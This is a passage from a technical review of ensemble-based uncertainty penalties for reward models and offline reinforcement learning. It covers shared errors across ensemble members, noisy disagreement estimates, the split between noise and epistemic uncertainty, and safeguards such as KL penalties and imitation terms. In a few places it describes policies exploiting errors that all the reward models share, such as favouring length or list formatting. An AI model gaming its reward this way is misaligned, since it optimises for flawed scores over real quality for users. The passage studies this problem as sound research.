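But models are rarely equally accurate on everything. Suppose the shared error has a variance of 0.2 for all answers, while the individual errors have a variance of 0.2 for ordinary answers and 2 for unusual ones. The error variance of a five-model average then rises from 0.24 for ordinary answers to 0.60 for unusual ones, and expected disagreement rises from 0.16 to 1.60. Disagreement is a good guide to error when, as here, options differ mainly in how large the individual errors are, but it misleads when they differ mainly in how correlated the errors are. We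 can't determine by algebra which case is more common.

### Why the scores alone can't reveal a shared error

Suppose five reward models all give a long answer 8 and a short answer 6. The long answer may be two points better. Or both answers could be worth 7, with all five models adding a point for length and subtracting one for brevity. The scores are the same in both cases, so no statistic computed from them, including the disagreement between models, can distinguish the two.

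Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Any adjustment h that averages zero over the possible answers to a prompt can be added to each answer's true quality and subtracted from every model's error without changing any score. The disagreement between models also stays the same, but the shared error changes. Detecting the shared error therefore requires either outside evidence about quality or an assumption about what that error looks like.

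Outside evidence also has errors. If researchers measure the models' errors against a noisy judge, the judge's noise is added equally to every measured error and cannot be distinguished from error the models share. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the average's true error variance was 0.625, but a judge with a noise variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.63. Using two judges with independent noise lowered the estimate to 0.62. But independent judges may be hard to find. Two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them was a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts.

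Real reward models seem to share much of their error. Afrin and Shihab estimate that averaging four of them, from three model families, reduced error variance only as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. Their estimate may overstate how much error the models share, because they measured the errors against another reward model.

They also compared scoring rules on maths problems with known answers, so no judge was needed. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each problem from a very small language model, and 44 of the 120 test problems had at least one correct candidate. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer on 12 problems, while using the minimum or penalising uncertainty each gave 13. The best single model alone gave 9. None of these differences from the mean was statistically reliable, and a test this small could have detected only a large advantage for the two cautious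 rules.

### Five scores give a noisy penalty

Even when true spread follows error, a small ensemble measures it badly. If k scores come from a normal distribution with variance σ², and s² is the usual estimate of that variance, then (k − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution has a mean of k − 1 and a variance of 2(k − 1). The relative error of s² is therefore

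√(2/(k − 1))

For five models this gives the 71% that Hahami and colleagues reported. Getting it down to 10% would take 201 models.

If two options have the same true variance and each variance is estimated from five models, one estimate will be at least double the other about 52% of the time, and at least four times the other about 21% of the time. If one option's true variance is twice the other's, the estimates will still rank them in the wrong order 26% of the time.

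A penalty adds this noise to the ranking. When all options have the same true spread, the individual errors of five models give their plain average a variance of 0.20σ². Subtracting one estimated standard deviation raises the variance to about 0.32σ², roughly that of a plain average of three models. The penalty is worth using only if its benefits elsewhere outweigh this loss of precision.

### Reward models fine-tuned from one language model

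Gleave and Irving (2022) ran the most direct early test of disagreement between reward models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They built each ensemble from copies of one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new, randomly initialised final layer, and trained the whole network on people's choices between pairs of summaries. They also bootstrapped the data, so that for each model, every comparison had an even chance of counting twice or not at all.

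Their first experiment used spread for active learning, where a system chooses which examples people should label. The system repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and requested the label for the one that seemed most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving tried three ways of choosing:

- the comparison on which the ensemble disagreed most
- the comparison about which the model was least confident
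- the comparison rated highest by one randomly chosen member

None did significantly better than choosing at random.

This could have happened even with a good measure of uncertainty, if all the comparisons were about equally informative. Random selection is often a strong baseline. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no gain from active selection when training language models of up to 7 billion parameters on preferences. Its selection rule did not use an ensemble.

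Gleave and Irving therefore tested the uncertainty estimates themselves. They trained one model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew artificial labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on part of the artificial data, and compared the disagreement among each ensemble's models with the ensemble's error.

The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three models and 0.36 with 42, the best result. A correlation of 0.36 explains about 13% of the variance. If disagreement and error followed a joint normal distribution, then of any two comparisons, the one with more disagreement would have the larger error about 62% of the time. Larger models gave slightly better estimates, and bootstrapping made no significant difference.

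With three models, sampling noise explains some of the weak correlation, because the relative error of the variance is 100%. But with 42 models it is only 22%, and the correlation was still low. Gleave and Irving suspect that the models were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. The ensemble's average probabilities, by contrast, were well calibrated. When the ensemble gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time.

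The study covers only summaries, and its largest models had 1.3 billion parameters. It also didn't test a penalty, although an uncertainty estimate that is only weakly related to error is a poor basis for one.

### More models can converge on the same mistake

Adding models to an ensemble makes its mean and spread more precise, but doesn't remove an error the models share. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) work out how this affects a language model trained with a KL penalty. They assume that the reward models are independent draws from some distribution, such as repeated training runs, and that training finds the best possible policy.

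As the number of reward models n grows, the policy's true quality approaches that of a policy trained on the expected reward, which is the average over all possible runs. The bound on the gap shrinks as 1/√n, so quadrupling the ensemble roughly halves it. The policy approaches the best one available if the expected reward equals the true reward, but if all the runs tend to overrate long answers, it approaches a policy that exploits this error.

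The KL weight determines how much the error distorts the policy. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/KL weight), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose two answers are equally good and were equally likely before training, but every reward model overrates one of them by a point. That answer becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other with a KL weight of 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely with a weight of 0.1.

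A penalised ensemble's score for an answer also converges, to the expected reward minus λ times the standard deviation across training runs. The penalty corrects the shared error only if the runs disagree about the overrated answers. They may disagree little about hacks that raise the score from every reward model, such as the list formatting that Eisenstein and colleagues observed. The result is theoretical, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on ensembles.

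### Disagreement in larger language models

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) gives a reason to expect disagreement between models to shrink as they grow. A large model may act like an average of many smaller predictors, and averages of many predictors resemble one another. Random forests, which explicitly average many decision trees, disagree less with each other as the number of trees in each forest increases, but any error common to all the trees would remain.

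*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured how much of the error in next-token prediction is revealed by disagreement between models. It split the loss that a perfect predictor could avoid into two parts. The first is the improvement from averaging several models' log-probabilities, which exactly equals their disagreement. The second is the loss that remains after averaging, which disagreement can't reveal.

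Disagreement fell slowly with model size. For pairs of Qwen models, the fitted trends imply that ten times as many parameters reduce disagreement by 24% and the remaining loss by 47%. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of the avoidable loss, though still the smaller share. Extrapolating to a trillion parameters puts its share at 13% to 33% across six model families, but these estimates depend on an uncertain guess about how predictable text is.

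They also tested whether disagreement identifies the contexts where predictions are poor, treating a stronger model's predictions as the truth. The table gives the share of the variance in error (R²) that each measure predicted for the largest models tested in four families. Entropy measures how evenly a single model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

| Model family | Ensemble disagreement | One model's entropy |
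|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| DataDecide | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Delphi | 0.35 | 0.12 |

These figures are more encouraging than those of Gleave and Irving, and most of these models had separate pretraining runs. But the test favours disagreement, because it measures how well disagreement predicts the average error of the individual models, which includes the disagreement itself. For a penalty on an ensemble's mean to work, disagreement must predict the error that remains after averaging, which is harder.

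### What shared training does to spread

The members of most reward-model ensembles have far more in common than these language models do. *RewardUQ* lists many designs in which the members use the same pretrained model and differ only in a small final section or in adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Even when developers fine-tune every weight, copies of one pretrained model tend to end up in the same region of possible weights, according to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025).

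Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much shared training reduces disagreement between models. They trained small models together for part of a run, then separately on the same data in different orders. Models that separated halfway through had about 63% less disagreement than fully independent ones. By extrapolation, models that separated with a tenth of the run left would have about 82% less. Training only adapters after the split cut disagreement by a further factor of two to four.

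A larger λ could compensate for a smaller spread if every option's spread shrank by the same proportion, but the remaining disagreement may no longer follow error. Forcing models to disagree is not an easy fix. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a training term that rewarded disagreement, spread rose at every model size, but the individual models got worse by nearly as much as the average gained.

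Spread can also depend on arbitrary training settings. Young proves that if training leads every network to the same predictor, disagreement falls to zero even when the data leave the answer open. In another case, where the networks fit the training data exactly, the variance of their predictions for a new input is

α² × (squared length of the part of the input that the data leave undetermined)

where α is the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling α quadruples the variance, although the networks have learned from the same data. The second factor is larger for unfamiliar inputs, however, so spread may still rank inputs sensibly when its size means little.

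### A robot that trusts its model on a slippery floor

In tests by Lu and colleagues, several penalties tracked the errors of learned robot models fairly well. But Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found a case where disagreement moved in the opposite direction to the models' errors. They trained three models to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a block. All three used the same pretrained image encoder, which stayed fixed during training. They measured error as the distance between the block's predicted and true positions.

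Under normal conditions, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead. It fell to 0.22 for predictions 15 steps ahead, where each prediction feeds into the next.

Khan and Šiljak then made the floor slippery, so that the block kept sliding after a push. The models' errors rose to 2.8 times their normal level, but their disagreement fell by 23%. A penalty on disagreement would therefore have been smaller on the slippery floor, even though the predictions were much worse. A change in lighting, which did not affect the block's movement, raised disagreement by 13%.

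The cause seems to be a blind spot that all the models share. Each model receives three consecutive images, which show how the block has been moving. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier images with copies of the latest one, removing all signs of motion, the predictions hardly got worse. None of the models was using the evidence that the floor had changed, so the change would not make their predictions disagree. Comparing each prediction with the next real image revealed the change, which fits the proof that detecting shared error requires outside evidence.

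The experiment covers one task, and the three models were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original model they imitate. But the original model also ignored the block's motion, so more training is unlikely to fix this.

### When spread is more informative

Disagreement has worked better with smaller models trained from scratch. Gleave and Irving point out that Christiano and colleagues used ensemble disagreement to choose which preferences to collect in simulated robot tasks and Atari games, and that it made learning more efficient in about three quarters of them. Such models don't start from the same pretrained features, so they can differ more where data are scarce.

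Disagreement between models can still indicate their errors when they share a pretrained model. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (2025) describes an ensemble of separately fine-tuned models that predict the forces on atoms. The ensemble's uncertainty correlated adequately with its error, although that error was roughly four times the original model's.

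Separate pretraining helps make models' errors different, but using models from different companies doesn't guarantee it. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar mistakes than two Qwen judges of different sizes did. Afrin and Shihab cite a panel of nine leading judges from seven model families that was equivalent to only about two independent votes.

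Greater diversity also leaves less for a penalty to correct, as the results from Eisenstein and colleagues' pretraining ensembles suggested.

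## Is the measured uncertainty mostly noise in the data?

A penalty should mark down options with little data. If the uncertainty it subtracts comes mostly from randomness in the outcomes, the penalty will either change very little or steer the choice away from noisy options instead. This could explain some weak results with reward models, because people's preferences are noisy, but not the weak results on simulated robots, whose movements have almost no noise.

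### Noise plus disagreement

Suppose each model in an ensemble predicts an outcome as a bell curve with mean μᵢ and variance vᵢ. Pick a model at random and draw an outcome from its curve. The expected square of that outcome is the average of vᵢ + μᵢ². Subtracting the square of the average mean gives the law of total variance:

total variance = average of the vᵢ + variance of the μᵢ

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) uses the first term to measure aleatoric uncertainty and the second to measure epistemic uncertainty. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the same split for ensembles of neural networks. If two models predict 4 and 6, each with a noise variance of 9, the total variance is 10, and only 1 of that comes from the models' disagreement.

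MOPO's world-model penalty uses only the first term, MOReL's uses only the second, and the ensemble variance that Lu and colleagues tested uses both.

### When a penalty changes the choice

Let option A have the higher mean, and write m for an option's mean and u for its uncertainty. The penalty switches the choice to B if m_B − λu_B is greater than m_A − λu_A, which rearranges to

λ(u_A − u_B) > m_A − m_B

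Only the difference in uncertainty matters. If both options are equally uncertain, no value of λ will change the choice.

Suppose the epistemic standard deviation is 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, and the noise in both has a standard deviation of 1.0. Variances add, so A's total standard deviation is √(0.36 + 1) and B's is √(0.09 + 1). In the last row of the table, B's noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 instead.

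| Quantity penalised | A | B | Extra penalty on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic deviation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30λ |
| Total deviation, equal noise | 1.17 | 1.04 | 0.12λ |
| Total deviation, more noise in B | 1.17 | 1.53 | −0.36λ |

With equal noise, the penalty still falls more heavily on A, but by a smaller margin. If A's mean is 0.2 higher, a penalty on epistemic deviation switches the choice once λ exceeds 0.67, while a penalty on total deviation requires λ above 1.64. A larger λ can make up for this. A variance penalty doesn't have the problem because equal noise cancels when the variances are subtracted (1.36 − 1.09 = 0.36 − 0.09).

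Noise does more damage when it differs between options. In the last row, B has less epistemic uncertainty than A but gets the larger penalty, and raising λ makes this worse. This reversal begins once B's noise exceeds 1.13, only 13% more than A's.

Depeweg and colleagues show that mixing the two kinds of uncertainty can worsen results in a related task, choosing which data to collect. In a small simulation with very uneven noise, collecting data where epistemic uncertainty was highest gave a test log-likelihood of 1.18, compared with 0.57 for total uncertainty (higher is better). In another test, the two measures behaved similarly and the results were almost equal.

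Penalising noise can make sense when the goal is to avoid risk. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes argue in *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) that a risk-averse policy should avoid bad outcomes whether they come from ignorance or from chance. They report that their method did better than existing ones on risk-sensitive objectives in noisy environments and was competitive on noise-free benchmarks. Depeweg and colleagues propose separate weights for the two kinds of uncertainty, which would let someone who cares only about average reward ignore the noise.

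### Can current methods separate the two?

Separate weights are useful only if the two estimates measure different things. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 19 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Twelve of the methods estimate both noise and epistemic uncertainty for each image. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, so both estimates gave the images much the same order.

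Some overlap is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues put the correlation from this overlap at 0.45 or less. They got a correlation of only 0.15 by pairing an ordinary classifier with a separate measure of how far an image lies from the training data.

Other tests found similar mixing. On photographs of faces, *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) compared both estimates with how much people disagreed about the emotion shown. The rank correlation with human disagreement was 0.66 for the noise estimate and nearly as high, at 0.59, for the epistemic estimate. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, added pictures of house numbers to the CIFAR-10 test images. A five-model ensemble's epistemic estimate rose with its noise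 estimate and was not systematically higher for the unfamiliar pictures.

However, good estimates of epistemic uncertainty and noise will be correlated if the true quantities are. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, therefore changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. They varied the amount of training data, which should affect only the epistemic estimate, and then shuffled a growing share of the labels, which should affect mainly the noise estimate.

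For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.015 with the accuracy lost to shuffled labels. The noise estimate was badly contaminated, and its correlation with the accuracy lost to having less data was 0.947. A penalty needs only the epistemic estimate, so it is better for the noise estimate to be the contaminated one. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) also found that a neural ensemble's epistemic estimate stayed very low when up to 75% of the labels were random.

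The results changed when De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks from one pretrained model. Each estimate then had a correlation above 0.9 with the kind of uncertainty it should ignore. Developers usually build reward-model ensembles this way, so those ensembles may have the same problem, although the test used small image classifiers.

The true uncertainty is unknown in most real datasets, so Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, kept the inputs from 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from known distributions. Across 312 regression tasks, epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from ignorance) was generally harder to estimate than noise. The 17 methods had average rank correlations with the truth of 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.42 to 0.86 for noise.

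The mixing was milder here. The true noise and the true posterior variance had a correlation of 0.42, and an ordinary neural ensemble's estimates of the two had a correlation of 0.36. Most methods still missed part of the epistemic uncertainty, because they measured the spread of plausible answers but not the systematic error in their own predictions.

Estimating noise and reducible error separately has so far done little to improve decisions. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) studied which images a classifier should decline to label, using datasets in which several people had labelled each image. On CIFAR-10, the true noise and the true reducible error were correlated at 0.87, so it was a poor test of whether separate estimates help. On two datasets where ranking the images by total error gave a clearly different order from ranking them by reducible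 error, combining a method's two estimates closed only 4% and 9% of the gap between its best single estimate and the optimum.

Training the epistemic and aleatoric estimates separately may work better. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses different parts of a network for the two estimates and trains them on different targets. This substantially reduced the correlation between the estimates on five benchmarks.

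### Measured noise can be model error

A model learns how noisy the outcomes are from the errors in its own predictions. If the true noise has variance σ² and the prediction is off by b, the average squared error is

σ² + b²

The model can't separate noise in the data from error in its own prediction, so the noise variance it learns is the sum of the true noise variance and the squared prediction error. If the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the learned standard deviation is 0.51.

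*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows this with an ensemble fitted to an artificial curve. One part of the curve oscillates rapidly but has almost no noise, and all the models failed to follow it. Their noise estimates were too high there, while their disagreement stayed low. A penalty on predicted noise would therefore have caught some of this shared error, which a penalty on disagreement would have missed.

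Ni and colleagues note that researchers have interpreted penalties like MOPO's as measuring noise, ignorance or both. If a simulated robot's next state follows exactly from its current state and action, the true noise is zero, and any noise that a model predicts is a sign of the model's own error. This helps to explain why MOPO's penalty works on simulated robots. The same penalty could behave very differently in an environment with real noise.

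Most standard robot benchmarks have no such noise. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found too few datasets with random dynamics, apart from the Atari games. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) had to add noise to the robots' actions and to the rewards in the ant mazes to make these tasks random. The industrial benchmark in *NeoRL* (2021), however, simulates systems such as gas turbines and is highly random.

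Noise in the data therefore can't explain why penalising disagreement barely raised NEUBAY's average score on the D4RL robots, or why FQL often did as well with the mean of two value estimates as with the minimum. The networks may still have disagreed for reasons unrelated to error, such as their random starting weights, but that would be a flaw in the uncertainty estimate rather than noise in the data.

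### Noisy preference labels

Noise is a more plausible explanation for the measured uncertainty in reward models, but label noise doesn't directly add to the spread of an ensemble's scores. *RewardUQ* notes that the standard statistical model of preferences treats each answer's reward as a fixed number and each label as a coin flip whose odds depend on the difference between the two answers' rewards. On that assumption, all the uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic.

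Noise can still raise epistemic uncertainty when data are limited. If a bandit arm's rewards have a noise standard deviation of σ, their average after n trials has a standard error of σ/√n. After 25 trials, this is 0.1 if σ is 0.5 and 0.2 if σ is 1.0. The noisier arm's average is less reliable, so a penalty based on the standard error correctly lowers its estimate more.

The same effect appears in the theory of offline reinforcement learning. In *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), the penalty for an action includes a term that depends on the variance of its outcomes. In an environment without randomness, that term is zero and the remaining uncertainty shrinks as 1/n.

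This fits the finding of Coste and colleagues that the cautious rules gained more over the mean when the labels were noisy. If label noise made a penalty useless, adding noise should have reduced that advantage. However, they gave every label the same chance of being flipped. Real raters disagree more about some questions than others, and this unevenness can make a penalty fall on the wrong answers.

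Much of that unevenness is probably between prompts, since people disagree more about jokes than about arithmetic. Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, so uncertainty that all the candidates share equally will not affect the choice. The penalty would distort the choice mainly when raters disagree more about one kind of answer than another, such as more about blunt replies than bland ones.

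Researchers could test this directly with preference data that include several ratings of each comparison, such as the four public datasets used in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026). If an ensemble's spread is largest on the answers that divide raters, even where there are plenty of ratings, then penalizing that spread lowers the scores of controversial answers rather than poorly understood ones.

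## Do other parts of the system already supply the caution?

A penalty adds little if something else already keeps the system away from options with unreliable scores. Systems that only average their estimates often have this kind of safeguard, such as a KL penalty, a term that rewards imitation, or the long rollouts that stop NEUBAY's value estimates from exploding. If these safeguards are why penalties add so little, removing them should make the penalty useful again. Experiments support this for some systems and contradict it for others.

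### Where the penalised score comes from

The expression that Hahami and colleagues use to connect the scoring rules, −β log(average of e^(−r/β)), is the score that an answer gets after an imagined opponent has shifted probability towards low scores. If p is the distribution of scores that the reward models give the answer, the opponent picks the distribution Q that minimises

(average score under Q) + β × KL(Q, p)

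where KL(Q, p) is the KL divergence of Q from p. The minimum takes four steps to find:

1. Let Z be the average of e^(−r/β) under p, and let Q* be the distribution p(r) × e^(−r/β)/Z, which gives extra weight to low scores.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = −β log Z − β log(Q*(r)/p(r)).
3. Putting this r into the opponent's total turns it into −β log Z + β × KL(Q, Q*).
4. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the opponent picks Q*, and the total is −β log Z.

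When β is large, e^(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, so Z is close to 1 − m/β and the result approaches the mean, m. With k models, the result always lies between the lowest score and the lowest score plus β log k, so it approaches the lowest score as β shrinks. If the scores are normally distributed with variance s², then Z is e^(−m/β + s²/(2β²)), and the result is exactly m − s²/(2β).

Option B from the first example, with scores of 9, 8, 7, 7 and 4, shows all three cases.

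| β | Exact expression | m − s²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.85 | 6.86 |
| 1 | 5.49 | 5.60 |
| 0.1 | 4.16 | −7.00 |

Option A scores 6 throughout, so the exact rule prefers B until β falls below about 1.6.

The argument for caution assumes an opponent. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version without one, by averaging over the uncertainty in a standard Bayesian model of KL-penalised training. An answer's score is then β log(average of e^(r/β)), which for normal scores is m + s²/(2β). Uncertainty raises this score, so the mathematics supports caution only for someone who already has a reason to fear the worst case.

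### Does a strong KL penalty make the mean sufficient?

Hahami and colleagues conclude that the mean is essentially optimal under heavy KL regularisation. This depends on setting β equal to the KL weight used in training, which they do "for simplicity", though they note that the two need not be equal. The KL weight limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, while β limits how far the opponent can shift the scores. When the two are set equal, a larger KL weight shrinks the penalty by definition.

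In practice, researchers choose the KL weight β and the penalty weight λ separately. A KL weight of 0.01 worked well for Coste and colleagues, and the rule λ = 1/(2β) would then give a penalty weight of 50. They used penalty weights such as 0.1 and 0.5, which under the rule correspond to KL weights of 5 and 1.

A weaker version of the conclusion holds even if the two are separate. A strong KL penalty makes the choice between the mean and a cautious rule matter less. Under a weak penalty, a one-point change in an answer's score can change its odds by a factor of thousands, but at a KL weight of 10 it changes them by a factor of only 1.1. A strong penalty also weakens the effect of the reward itself in the same way, so the rules agree partly because training hardly changes the policy.

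*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a better argument for plain estimates. For any rewards between 0 and 1, the best KL-penalised policy changes the reference policy's probability of each answer by at most a factor of e^(1/KL weight), up or down. Data that cover one possible best policy therefore cover all the others to some degree. The KL penalty has already ruled out the policies that the data miss entirely, whereas in an ordinary bandit the best policy always picks one arm, which may not appear in the log at all.

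Wu and colleagues prove that training on the plain estimates then needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε to come within ε of the best policy. Earlier work had proved the same rate for pessimistic methods. In simulations, the plain estimates did about as well as the more elaborate rules.

However, the guarantee weakens quickly as the KL weight decreases. Their bound for online learning contains the factor e^(1/KL weight), which is 148 at a weight of 0.2 and about 10⁴³ at 0.01. They also measure success by reward minus the KL penalty, so a policy can be nearly optimal even when the penalty keeps its quality well below the best achievable.

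Coste and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because with noisy labels the mean needed a KL weight ten times that of the cautious rules to perform at its best.

### Staying close to the recorded actions

Offline reinforcement learning has a similar safeguard, behaviour cloning or imitation. Training rewards the policy for actions with high estimated values but penalises it for departing from the recorded actions. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents policy constraints and uncertainty penalties as two remedies for unreliable value estimates outside the data.

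An imitation term and a penalty on spread can replace each other. Suppose every action is equally good, but the estimated value rises by one point for each unit of distance from the recorded action. An imitation term subtracts α × distance², so the policy stops at a distance of 1/(2α). Adding a penalty on spread that subtracts half a point per unit halves that distance, as doubling α would.

If α is 0.1, the penalty reduces the policy's distance from 5 to 2.5 and cuts the overestimate of its chosen action by 2.5 points. If α is 10, the distance is only 0.05 even without the penalty, and adding it cuts the overestimate by 0.025 points. But if the estimates were right and much better actions lay five units away, the strong imitation term would also keep the policy from reaching them.

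An early experiment favoured constraining the policy directly. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) trained a hopper policy on expert data to choose the actions on which an ensemble of 4 or 10 value networks disagreed least. The value estimates stayed stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ, the paper's own method, which restricts the policy to actions like those in the data. The paper suggests that a larger ensemble might have worked but would have required much more computation. An and colleagues later needed hundreds of networks on some hopper datasets.

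An imitation term was also one of the differences between FQL, which did well with a plain mean, and REM, which failed with one.

### Networks that can't extrapolate without limit

Layer normalisation kept NEUBAY's predicted states from growing out of control, and it can do the same for value estimates. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) shows that it limits the estimate for every action, whether or not the action appears in the dataset. The paper's method, RLPD, has no imitation term and learns online while drawing half of each training batch from an offline dataset.

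The proof is short. Let ψ be the normalised signals in the last hidden layer and w the weights that turn them into a value estimate. The network first replaces negative signals with zero, which gives relu(ψ). Then

|Q(s, a)| = |w · relu(ψ)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖relu(ψ)‖ ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖ψ‖ ≤ ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w. The first inequality holds because the product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, and the second because setting entries to zero can't make a vector longer. The third assumes that normalisation gives ψ a length of at most 1. In the usual form of layer normalisation the length is the square root of the number of units, or 16 for RLPD's layers of 256, which makes the limit 16 times larger but still finite.

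This caution differs from a penalty because the limit is the same for every action, so it doesn't discourage the policy from trying unfamiliar ones. Errors below the limit can still occur, and the limit can rise if w grows during training. The limit mainly prevents the runaway growth that bootstrapping can cause.

Ball and colleagues tested RLPD with and without layer normalisation on three robotic-hand tasks, using only 22 expert demonstrations. RLPD did better than earlier methods had done with the full dataset of 500 trajectories, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the three tasks. Layer normalisation mattered less with more data. On the full dataset, removing it made results less reliable on two of the tasks but slightly improved the average on the third. Removing it made no clear difference on the D4RL running robots.

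RLPD trains ten value networks, or critics. Its training target uses either the estimate of one critic picked at random, which on average equals the mean of all ten, or the lower of two critics' estimates. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced the minimum of two critics to limit overestimation, and many later algorithms copied it.

Ball and colleagues found that whether it was better to take the minimum depended on the environment. They kept the minimum for the running robots and the robotic hand but dropped it for the ant mazes and for tasks with only images as input. Taking the minimum clearly hurt performance on the largest maze and on an image-based humanoid walking task.

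Layer normalisation was present in all of these tasks, so it does not always make the minimum unnecessary. The explanation predicts that the minimum would have helped in the mazes without layer normalisation, but Ball and colleagues tested the two choices separately and don't report whether it would have.

### Good policies from the wrong rewards

The data can supply caution too. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained offline algorithms on D4RL datasets after replacing the true rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. The table shows how well the resulting policies did at the real task. All the results except those for imitation come from ATAC, which is pessimistic by design.

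| Dataset | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On hopper-medium, an algorithm trained to get the lowest possible reward did better than one trained on the true reward. A hopper episode ends when the robot falls, and Li and colleagues had removed the falls themselves from the data, so the robot must stay upright to remain in situations the data covers. The policy that collected the data kept the robot up for an average of 457 steps out of 1,000, and ATAC with zero rewards kept it up for nearly all of them. In this dataset, a run's score is almost proportional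 to its length, so staying upright is enough for a high score.

The halfcheetah robot can't end an episode by falling, so all its episodes have the same length. Training with wrong rewards scored about the same as imitation on halfcheetah-medium but much worse on the medium-expert data, which contain both good and mediocre ways to keep going. The reward also mattered more on replay data, because they too contain many ways to stay within familiar situations.

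The data alone did not produce these results. Imitation learning on the same kind of data scored only 53.3 on hopper-medium, because copying each action doesn't stop small errors from leading to a fall later. ATAC accounts for later consequences and avoids actions that lead to situations outside the data. Li and colleagues attribute the effect to pessimism combined with data in which staying within familiar situations happens to be good. They also count imitation terms in offline algorithms as a form of pessimism.

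In the earlier comparisons, pessimism produced some of its largest gains on Hopper-medium, both in SAC-N and as a penalty added to NEUBAY. Those gains may come mostly from keeping the robot in familiar situations, which doesn't require an accurate estimate of uncertainty. If so, a method that already does this in another way would gain little from a penalty, even one that tracked error perfectly.

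The wrong-reward scores are somewhat inflated, though, because for each dataset and kind of reward, Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism that gave the best true score in trial runs. Someone with only the wrong rewards could not have done this.

Filtering the data can also provide safety directly. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from 16 offline safety datasets and trained ATAC on what was left, with no other information about safety. ATAC met the safety limit on nine of the 16, though on one of those it was right at the limit. The best specialised method for each dataset met the limit on seven, although those methods had learned from the unsafe steps too. ATAC failed badly on tasks where the robot had to circle, reaching up to six times the limit.

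Later researchers have used wrong rewards to check their datasets. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses all three kinds to identify datasets on which a learned reward can't be judged fairly, because policies do well without it. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports the score with zero rewards for every task and notes that the reward has little effect on offline algorithms when all the data come from experts. The same check would be useful when comparing penalties with averages.

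### Removing the safeguards

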